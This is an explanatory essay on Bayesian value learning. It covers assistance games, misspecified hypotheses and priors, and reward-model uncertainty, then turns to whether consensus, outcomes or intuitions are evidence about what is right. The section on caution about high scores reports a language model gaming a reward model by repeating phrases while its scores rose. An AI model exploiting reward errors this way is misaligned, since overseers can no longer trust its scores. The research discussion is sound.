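Assistance games are hard to solve, and earlier work used fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Its assistant helps a player build a house in the game Minecraft but can't see the player's plan. The assistant predicts the finished house and the player's next actions, and uses both predictions to plan ahead.

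With a simulated player, the assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 200 to 158. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed that the assistant removed other wrong blocks after they broke one or two.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method for language models that makes the same kind of calculation as in the calendar example. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

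In one test, an assistant had to cook for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences and satisfied 56–59% of the hidden ones. A model trained to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

Another test used ambiguous questions, and some of the simulated users could correct a wrong answer. With these users, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, while the other methods needed more. Ordinary reasoning models asked for very little clarification when set to reason at length. They seem to have spent the extra effort on writing a better answer, without checking that they had understood the question.

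These results concern houses, recipes and factual questions, on which people's wishes are usually more settled than they were in the kidney interviews.

### Becoming confident in a wrong answer

So far the hypotheses have included the true values. Suppose instead that the woman keeps the weekly call whenever her brother is ill and usually skips it when he is well. Neither of the assistant's hypotheses includes his health. He has been well for weeks, and the assistant has repeatedly seen her skip the call. It expects her to skip a call with probability 0.8 if she puts free time first and 0.3 if she puts family first.

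| Skipped calls observed | Probability that she puts free time first | Value of asking before cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.04 |

If each question carries a penalty of 0.5, the assistant stops asking after the third skipped call. When her brother falls ill, it cancels the call without checking and she loses 20. It tracked its uncertainty only about which of its two hypotheses was right. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as the weakness of methods that never consider whether all their hypotheses are wrong.

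A learner can also be wrong about which options a person noticed, as with Alice and the bakery. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts because she hasn't noticed a larger, cheaper one. Suppose a robot thinks she saw both and would choose the flashy pack with probability 0.9 if she likes flashy packaging and 0.1 if she wants value for money. The robot would then treat her purchase as 9 to 1 evidence that she likes flashy packaging. But the purchase is not evidence for either preference, because she would have bought the only pack she noticed in both cases.

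Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated people who demonstrated paths through grids containing lava. They sorted the errors into five kinds. The median loss was zero for each kind, because the robot usually chose an equally good path. Some errors helped, and the gains and losses cancelled out on average if the person would have shown the same path from either set of options.

The worst losses came when the robot wrongly thought the person could take the best path and also didn't know about some of the paths they could take. Some of these losses were about ten times the largest losses from the two most similar kinds of error. In extreme cases, the person's choice looked like the worst one possible given their true values, and the robot learned the opposite of what they wanted.

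Wrong assumptions about how people choose can be just as damaging. In *Human irrationality* (2021), simulated people had various biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead. Treating all these people as merely noisy harmed a learner far more than the biases themselves did. However, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions about people's behaviour, the error in the inferred rewards grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. This is reassuring when the model is nearly right, but the robot in the peanut example makes a large error by giving a probability of 0.1 to a purchase that was certain.

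### Noticing a poor fit and widening the hypotheses

One remedy is for the system to detect when none of its hypotheses explains what a person does. Bobu and colleagues do this by inferring $\beta$, the consistency parameter in the noisy choice rule, together with the person's values. If the person seems to behave almost randomly under every hypothesis, the system should treat this as a sign that she cares about something its hypotheses leave out.

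Suppose a robot arm considers only whether a woman wants it higher or lower. She pushes it up three times and down three times, each time moving it further from herself. With a $\beta$ of 5 and a utility difference of 1, either hypothesis gives this sequence a probability of about 0.0000003. With a $\beta$ of 0, the probability is 1/64, about 50,000 times higher. The robot should therefore infer that $\beta$ is close to 0 and learn almost nothing about height from her pushes. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) reports that a method of this kind reduced unintended learning in a study where people physically corrected a robot arm.

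This check wouldn't have helped with the calendar. The skipped calls closely fit the hypothesis that the woman puts free time first, so the assistant had no sign of a problem until her brother fell ill. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake a missing value for slight noise, especially when the robot has many hypotheses and one fits by chance.

The assistant would have done better with a wider hypothesis space. Suppose it had started with a probability of 0.7 that she puts free time first, 0.2 that she puts family first and 0.1 that her priority depends on her brother's health. If the last hypothesis also predicts that she skips 80% of calls while he is well, the assistant can't distinguish it from the first after five skipped calls. When he falls ill, there is still a 13% chance that cancelling is a mistake, so the assistant asks her, because a question is worth about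 2.5.

Someone has to think of the extra hypothesis, though. Language models can suggest many more possibilities than a designer could list, as they do in REVOIR, but they may miss what matters to an unusual user.

### Caution about high scores

Another remedy is to distrust high scores that rest on little evidence. Developers often have a language model write many answers, then pick the one a reward model scores highest. If 100 answers are equally good and the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Training the language model to maximise such scores can exploit the errors even more. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes an extreme case in which the reward model's scores kept rising while the language model repeated words and phrases.

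A Bayesian reward model estimates how uncertain each score is, so the system can subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose one answer scores 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and another scores 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 1 and 2.2, so the system picks the second answer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses such uncertainty in training the language model, and estimates it from the disagreement between several reward models or by prompting a language model.

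These penalties work only if the system is uncertain where it is likely to be wrong. Several reward models trained on comparisons from people who enjoy flattery will probably all score flattery highly, and because they agree, the system will register little uncertainty. Penalties also favour familiar answers, which may not suit someone with unusual values.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) applies similar caution to the reward functions that designers write. It treats a reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and assumes only that the function works well in the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer tests a cleaning robot in homes without pets and writes a reward that mentions only dust. She might have written the same reward whether or not she cared about cats, so the robot should remain uncertain about whether she would mind it running into one.

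### Who chooses the prior?

A bad prior can make a system impossible to correct in time, even when the true values are among its hypotheses. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) imagine a person and a robot who will each add one block to a stack of two. There are two target shapes, one that needs both new blocks at the side and another that needs one at the side and one on top, added in either order.

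Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, but the robot gives that shape a probability of only 0.3. The robot expects her to put her block at the side every time if she wants that shape, and half the time if she wants the other. If she puts it there, the robot's probability for the correct shape rises to 0.46, still below half, so it puts its own block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the other shape and puts its block at the side. Either way, it completes the wrong shape, as it does whenever it starts with a probability above two-thirds for that shape.

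Lazarski and Fisac's solution is for the robot to expect the person to choose her move as a signal. The robot then interprets a block at the side as "both at the side", and a fully rational person can get either shape whatever the robot's prior is. But someone who ignores the robot and wants one block on top may still start at the side, and the robot would then build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fisac reply that such a robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control.

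The robot's designer usually chooses its prior, perhaps from market research on typical customers. Such a prior serves people with unusual values worst, as the group average does in partial pooling. Assistance games assume that the person knows the robot's prior, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* describes as unlikely in practice.

A speculative essay, *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), recommends a prior that spreads probability as widely as existing knowledge allows. A system that is certain of one moral theory can never learn that the theory is wrong. But a broad prior depends on how the theories are listed. Suppose a designer lists three theories and gives each equal probability. If the designer replaces one theory with ten slightly different versions of it and again gives every entry equal probability, that theory's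 share rises from 33% to 83%. The essay suggests discounting theories that are nearly the same.

It also warns about "fanatical" theories, which attach enormous value to a few outcomes. If a theory with a probability of 0.001 assigned a value of −100,000 to cancelling a phone call, it would contribute −100 to the average and outweigh everything else in the calendar example. Putting all theories on the same scale would prevent this, but it would also remove real differences in how much is at stake. The assistant would then count wrongly cancelling the call as no worse than wrongly keeping it.

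*Embedding Ethical Priors into AI Systems* proposes to build widely shared moral principles into a system from the start. Developers would find these principles by studying ethical traditions, consulting experts and surveying the public, and could discard any that cause too much conflict. They would then express each principle as a number, such as a prior probability of 0.1 that an action restricting someone's autonomy is allowed. The paper describes experiments that could test the approach, but reports no results.

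This approach assumes that people agree on enough principles, that numbers can represent them, and that new evidence will refine them without overriding them. But enough evidence can override a prior. If the prior probability of 0.1 carries as much weight as ten cases, and reviewers then allow 60 out of 100 such actions, the probability rises to 0.55. Excluding contested principles also leaves the system with little guidance on the questions where a prior would matter most.

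One of the proposal's examples confuses values with beliefs. To reflect the value of human life, it gives a medical system a prior probability of 80% that a patient's illness is serious. If only 2% of patients with the same symptoms are seriously ill, the system will start with a false belief. It would be better to set the prior at 2% and count a missed serious illness as, say, 100 times worse than a false alarm. The system would still flag these patients for further tests, and it could tell them their real risk.

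The proposal's other methods mostly train a model on labelled examples, which is ordinary learning from human judgments. A prior would add more if it covered what can't be learned from feedback, such as how often people approve of things that are bad for them.

According to *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian ethics*, Beckstead argues that moral intuitions are especially noisy and biased, so we should rely more on our moral priors. This follows the same logic as partial pooling. But if designers base the prior on their own intuitions, it will contain the same errors, and relying on it more will make those errors harder to correct.

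Letting everyone affected contribute to the system's values creates a further problem, because people may misrepresent what they want. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that watches several people make choices and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Suppose a warmer office is worth 2 to Ann and a cooler one is worth 3 to Bob. The robot should choose the cooler office, but Ann can get the warmer one by acting as if it were worth 4 to her. She has no reason to do so if she would lose more than 2 by pretending, and Fickinger and colleagues examine how far such losses keep people honest.

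## Whether evidence about people's values is evidence about what is right

Suppose that everyone in a town reports their values honestly, and a model learns to predict their moral judgments perfectly. Most residents think that women shouldn't inherit land, so the model correctly predicts that they will condemn a daughter who claims her father's farm. This prediction gives no reason to think that the daughter has done anything wrong. David Hume questioned how anyone could move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, and his question applies here because even a perfect model of people's values only describes what those values are.

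The gap between what people value and what is right often makes little practical difference. An assistant deciding whether to cancel a woman's phone call mostly needs to know what she wants. The gap matters more when other people bear the consequences, as the daughter does, or when people wonder whether their own values are mistaken.

Bayes' rule shows what it would take to close the gap. Let $W$ be the claim that an act is wrong, and $J$ the fact that a group judges it wrong. Then

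$$\frac{P(W \mid J)}{P(\neg W \mid J)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(\neg W)} \times \frac{P(J \mid W)}{P(J \mid \neg W)}$$

If a group condemns 80% of wrong acts and 20% of acceptable ones, its condemnation multiplies the odds that an act is wrong by 4. If the townspeople would condemn the daughter with probability 0.9 whether or not she was doing wrong, their condemnation multiplies the odds by 1, so it is no evidence that she was. But nobody can measure these rates without already knowing which acts are wrong.

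### From what people do to what they should do

Young children quickly infer how something ought to be done from seeing how someone does it. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. In the second, an adult rummaged in a rubbish bag, pulled out some junk and did something arbitrary with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell with a piece of wood. A puppet then moved the shell in a different way. Some children objected, with remarks such as "You should not do it this way!" The table shows the children's average number of protests, out of a possible four.

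| How the adult acted | First experiment: objects from the adult's own bag | Second experiment: junk from a rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately, showing the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Deliberately, while the child happened to see | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| By accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the children inferred a general norm from one person's whim, but their measure of protest was broad. It included children who only showed the puppet the adult's method, some of whom may just have wanted to repeat the game. Children can also reasonably guess that an adult's odd but deliberate action follows some custom, since many such actions do. They go beyond the evidence when they treat the custom as binding on the puppet.

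Nichols argues that this kind of learning is rational, at least when children infer what a rule covers from the violations that adults point out. The children use the same statistical reasoning, such as the size principle, that they could use to work out which die was rolled from the numbers that came up. According to May, this helps Nichols answer critics of common-sense morality such as Peter Singer and Joshua Greene. If people learn moral distinctions by weighing evidence, those distinctions are not just the product of emotional reflexes, such as an aversion to harming someone at close range. Nichols adds that rules about a person's own actions serve human aims well because they are easy to follow and enforce.

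May objects that the evidence is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, which isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. A girl in the town who hears adults scold only women for claiming land can correctly infer that the rule applies only to women, but the rule may still be unjust.

Nichols can reply that rational learners will adopt more inclusive rules if they receive different evidence, but somebody has to change their mind first. May points out that Americans of many ages, ethnic groups and religious denominations became more accepting of gay people within a few decades, so new teaching for the young can explain only a small part of the change. A larger part may have come from people who respected a gay daughter's relationship and saw, without anyone in authority announcing a new rule, that they couldn't consistently reject others like it. The learners described earlier revised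 their principles to fit their attachments in much the same way.

### When most people agree

Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, argue that learners can also use the degree of consensus about a claim as evidence of whether it is true universally or only relative to some standard. May gives the example of an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month. When she hears people in films call it a summer month, she can explain the disagreement by supposing that both sides are right about their own hemisphere.

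Suppose a learner asks ten people whether they agree with a moral claim. The learner assumes that if the claim has a universal answer, each person gets it right with probability 0.9, and that if the answer is relative, every possible share of supporters is equally likely. A 9–1 split then favours the universal reading by about 2 to 1, while a 6–4 split favours the relative reading by about 16 to 1. But if the question is harder and each person is right only 60% of the time, the 6–4 split favours the universal reading by about 2 to 1. Disagreement about euthanasia could therefore mean that there is no single answer, or that the answer is hard to find.

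In experiments, Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols report in *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, people are more likely to treat a moral claim as universal when they hear that the vast majority agree with it than when they hear that a bare majority do. Americans also tend to think there is a universal answer about bank robbery but not about abortion, on which they disagree far more.

In their final study, Ayars and Nichols found that people who reject universalism still generally regarded highly unusual positions as mistaken. Similarly, if 49% of people say it is summer, 49% say it is winter and 2% say it is autumn, someone in the 2% should probably reconsider.

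People may also give these answers for social reasons. Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, propose that calling a moral claim universal can signal intolerance, while calling it relative can signal tolerance. Participants gave different answers when asked to respond in a way that would impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them. But just telling them that such a person would evaluate them had no effect, so concern for reputation may explain only part of the pattern.

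Even if a moral question has a universal answer, the majority may not have found it. People do treat agreement as relevant to whether it has. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, took 135 personal dilemmas, with 54,827 verdicts in all, from a Reddit forum where users judge who is at fault. They asked 2,159 people to judge two dilemmas each, showed most of them a summary of the forum's opinion without any arguments, and then asked again.

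| What participants saw | Changed their verdict or became less confident | Became more confident, among those who could |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How many people took each side | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

When participants saw only how certain each side was, they tended to move more towards a side the more certain it was. When they also saw how many people took each side, only the certainty of people who agreed with them was still clearly related to whether their judgments weakened. Chen and colleagues note that this may help a minority resist pressure, but may also protect mistaken judgments from correction. If confidence is a sign that people know something, a learner should take it into account on both sides.

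The researchers assigned the displays at random, but each side's certainty depended on the dilemma, so other features of the dilemmas may explain some of this pattern. The dilemmas also have no established correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the people who changed their minds improved their judgments.

### Learning from results

The outcomes of choices seem to be a firmer test of what is right than other people's opinions. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, participants faced a series of dilemmas and saw what happened after each choice. In one, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen with fear or cold is blocking the only ladder. Pushing him off would probably kill him but let the others escape.

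For half the participants, the option favoured by cost–benefit reasoning always turned out well, so pushing the man saved everyone behind him. For the other half, following the moral rule always turned out well, and if they pushed the man, the ladder fell with him and everyone drowned. In the first experiment, the share of participants choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52% to 68% over the 13 dilemmas in the first group and fell from 56% to 44% in the second.

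Maier, Cheung and Lieder compared two main explanations of this learning. In their Bayesian model, the learner estimates the probability that each way of deciding leads to a good result. It represents each estimate by a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is. If the learner starts with all probabilities equally plausible, each estimate is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, the earlier formula for expectations about new rules, where $k$ is now the number of good results out of $n$. After three good results from cost–benefit reasoning and two bad ones from following rules, the estimates are 4/5 and 1/4, so the learner will usually choose cost–benefit reasoning next.

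The alternative is a model-free learner that stores only a score for each way of deciding, with no estimate of how likely a good result is. After each result, simple reinforcement learning updates the score using the participant's own rating of that result, from −100 to 100. For example, if the score is 0, the learning rate is 0.2 and the participant rates the result at 60, the new score is 12.

The researchers also tested versions of both models in which people credited results to acting or holding back, rather than to a way of deciding. The dilemmas could distinguish these explanations because the rule sometimes required action, such as quitting a job that involved animal experiments. The table gives the estimated share of the third experiment's 834 participants whose choices each model explained best.

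| Model | Cost–benefit reasoning succeeded | Rules succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Beta distributions, learning about ways of deciding | 87% | 32% |
| Beta distributions, learning about acting or holding back | 4% | 56% |
| Model-free, learning about ways of deciding | 3% | 4% |
| Model-free, learning about acting or holding back | 2% | 4% |
| No learning | 3% | 4% |

The beta models fitted far better than the model-free models in both conditions. Some of this advantage may be because the beta models used only whether a result was good or bad, while the model-free models used the full rating. Learning to trust rules in general was probably harder than learning to trust cost–benefit reasoning, because the relevant rule changed from one dilemma to the next while the cost–benefit method stayed the same.

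What participants learned also affected how they gave away real money. In the second experiment, they divided £200 between two medical charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's decision. One charity promoted trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to develop vaccines faster. Participants gave it an average of £97.70 if cost–benefit reasoning had succeeded and £86.73 if following rules had. In the fourth experiment, what people had learned about ways of deciding still had such effects about two hours later, in what they thought was an unrelated study.

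Still, the participants judged the results by standards they already had. A factory owner who cares only about profit could likewise learn that hiding accidents works. People can use results to correct values that rest on false beliefs and to learn which way of deciding best serves a standard, but not to learn whether the standard is right. Maier and colleagues make a similar qualification, saying that such learning can benefit the greater good when people judge consequences impartially. The researchers also wrote the outcomes themselves, so the experiments aren't evidence of which method works better in real life.

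Someone might also think that pushing the man is wrong however many people it saves. Maier and colleagues estimate that at most 5% of people are this strict, because nearly everyone showed some learning from results. That estimate may be too low, because someone who refuses to kill under any circumstances could still learn from results in dilemmas about fraud or a stolen document.

### Intuitions as noisy data

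Another approach treats each moral intuition as an imperfect measurement of the moral truth. In *Why health is not special*, Robin Hanson (2002) compares moral theories to curves drawn through data points. A complicated curve can pass through every point, but if the points contain a lot of error, it mostly fits the error. Hanson argues that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the simpler our moral principles should be.

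Suppose a complex theory agrees with all ten of someone's intuitions and a simple one agrees with six. Before considering the intuitions, she thinks the simple theory is 20 times as probable as the complex one. She also expects each intuition to have the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Only the four intuitions on which the theories differ can then change how probable she should think one theory is relative to the other.

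| Probability that an intuition is wrong | Advantage to the complex theory from the intuitions | Probability of the simple theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6,561 to 1 | 0.003 |
| 0.30 | 30 to 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 5 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.45 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.90 |

In the essay *Minimal Morality*, Hanson considers what to believe if moral intuitions are extremely unreliable. He suggests relying on the simplest pattern in them, that it is usually good for people to get what they want if nobody else minds. For example, someone who drops a pencil and wants it back should pick it up. He extends this to a standard close to economic efficiency and argues that it can explain many familiar rules. By this standard, lying is usually bad because liars gain less than the people who believe them lose.

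A reader of the essay objected that picking up a pencil is hardly a moral case. Such examples also can't show how to weigh people's conflicting wishes, and most moral questions begin with such conflicts. Hanson treats disapproval as another preference to satisfy, so enough mildly disapproving neighbours could outweigh a couple's wish to live together.

A preference for simplicity also matters less as evidence accumulates. With 100 intuitions in the same proportions and an error rate of 0.4, the theories would differ on 40 of them, and the evidence would favor the complex theory by about 11 million to 1. But this calculation holds only if the errors are independent.

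### Truth, tracking and independence

Hanson's argument assumes that there is a moral truth, that intuitions track it, and that the errors in those intuitions are largely independent. Using consensus as evidence of what is right requires similar assumptions.

Another reader of *Minimal Morality* questioned whether there is a truth for intuitions to measure, since there can't be errors without a right answer. One reply is that an intuition can also be wrong by a person's own standards. Someone who condemns a stranger for what she excuses in a friend may decide, on reflection, that one of her judgments was a mistake. This reply allows for error, but her intuitions then measure her own considered values, which may differ from other people's.

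*A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian ethics* discusses the related objection that moral philosophy proceeds by pure reasoning and so doesn't use data. Beckstead replies that pure reasoning often works by trying examples too, as when a mathematics student checks whether every differentiable function is continuous. But moral philosophers have no agreed equivalent of the proof that the student can eventually find.

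Even if there is a moral truth, people's intuitions may not track it. Beckstead argues that intuitions are noisy and biased, citing past moral mistakes, psychological research on bias, and proofs that some of our strongest intuitions contradict each other. Noise and bias have different effects. Weighing something repeatedly helps if the scales are equally likely to read too high or too low, but if they always read two kilograms too high, it only makes the wrong answer look more certain. An upbringing that teaches people to favour their own group would cause this kind of consistent error in their intuitions.

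A defender can reply that all learning starts from trust that nobody has yet justified. Railton points out that infants must trust their senses and memory before they can gather evidence about whether these are reliable. This seems a good defence of starting with our intuitions. But a prejudiced man may go through life without the kind of correction a child gets from misjudging a step and tripping.

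Independence is probably the weakest of the three assumptions. People learn their values from the same parents, schools and books. If the judgments of $n$ people each have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is about as informative as this number of independent judgments:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If people's judgments have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, 1,000 of them provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones, and adding more people hardly helps. Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019) argue in *Simulating Metaethics* that relying on consensus itself threatens this independence. If people take agreement as a sign that there is a universal answer and adjust their views to fit, later observers will see even more agreement.

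Sytsma and colleagues simulated people who sampled one another's opinions. Those who believed in a single right answer adopted any view that seemed to have at least 70% support, and stopped believing in a single answer if opinion seemed almost evenly divided. Under some settings, a population of 1,000 that began evenly split between two views ended in complete agreement. Nothing in the simulation made either view correct, so the consensus was not evidence of truth. Such convergence can still be useful, for instance when people need a common greeting, but it also eliminated diversity of opinion.

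The best reply is to examine how people came to agree. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* stresses that an appeal to moral convergence needs a history of how moral views actually developed, because they can converge for reasons other than good argument. If isolated societies with different religions and economies all came to condemn torture, their agreement would be stronger evidence than the same agreement among people who had read the same influential book. Even then, the agreement could come from a bias that all humans have.

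### Three readings of the same probability

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 that the townspeople value keeping land under male ownership. What this implies about right and wrong depends on what moral claims are.

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. For the realist, the 0.95 is a fact about the town's psychology. To reach a probability that daughters shouldn't inherit, the realist needs a prior for that claim and an estimate of how well the residents' judgments track the truth. If the judgments don't track it at all, they give the realist no reason to change the prior.

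*Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) uses "relativism" broadly, for any view that a moral claim is right or wrong only by the standards of some culture or value system. For a simple relativist, the 0.95 comes close to being the probability that female inheritance is wrong by the town's standards. The relativist still has to say whose standards count, since the daughter may also belong to a church or a women's group that supports her. If the standards that count are those the residents would accept after reflection, a model of their current judgments could also get those standards wrong.

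An expressivist thinks that calling something wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. The 0.95 then describes the residents' attitudes, and an observer can accept it without sharing them. An observer who says that the residents are right takes their side. A probability that an act is wrong is harder for the expressivist to explain, because an attitude isn't obviously the kind of thing that can be probable. It might represent how strongly someone disapproves, or how likely she is to keep disapproving after further thought, but these can differ, since she may strongly disapprove of something and still expect to change her mind.

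The same mathematics is therefore compatible with all three views. We can't tell which view is right by fitting people's judgments better, because all three are consistent with the same description of what the residents value.

### More than conformity

Railton points out that "learning" is a success term, so moral learning has to mean more than absorbing whatever a community believes. He avoids assuming that any one moral theory is correct by using criteria that many theories share. On his account, moral thinking aims to be impartial, general and consistent, and doesn't rely on special authority. It also guides what people think and do, and treats benefits and harms to everyone affected as important in their own right.

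By these criteria, the girl in the town has learned a local norm if her reason for believing that women shouldn't inherit is that the elders say so. She has gone further if she asks whether the rule treats like cases alike and what the daughters lose by it. Railton cites evidence that children develop some of the necessary abilities early. At around 20 months, they notice whether someone has divided rewards fairly between other people. As they get older, they become more willing to trust an unfamiliar adult who has proved reliable over a caregiver who has been less reliable.

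The criteria still leave many questions open. A resident could defend the inheritance rule as a general policy that benefits everyone by keeping farms intact, and the dispute would then depend on facts about farming and on how to weigh the daughters' losses. Some people probably won't accept the criteria themselves. Those who base morality on a god's commands may reject the criterion of independence from special authority, and they could reasonably call it a moral position rather than a neutral test.

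They do, however, show that predictive accuracy doesn't measure the quality of a learner's moral argument. Suppose a learner in the town concluded that daughters should inherit, and used that conclusion to predict the residents' verdicts. It would score worse than a learner that repeated the local rule, even if it had the better argument.
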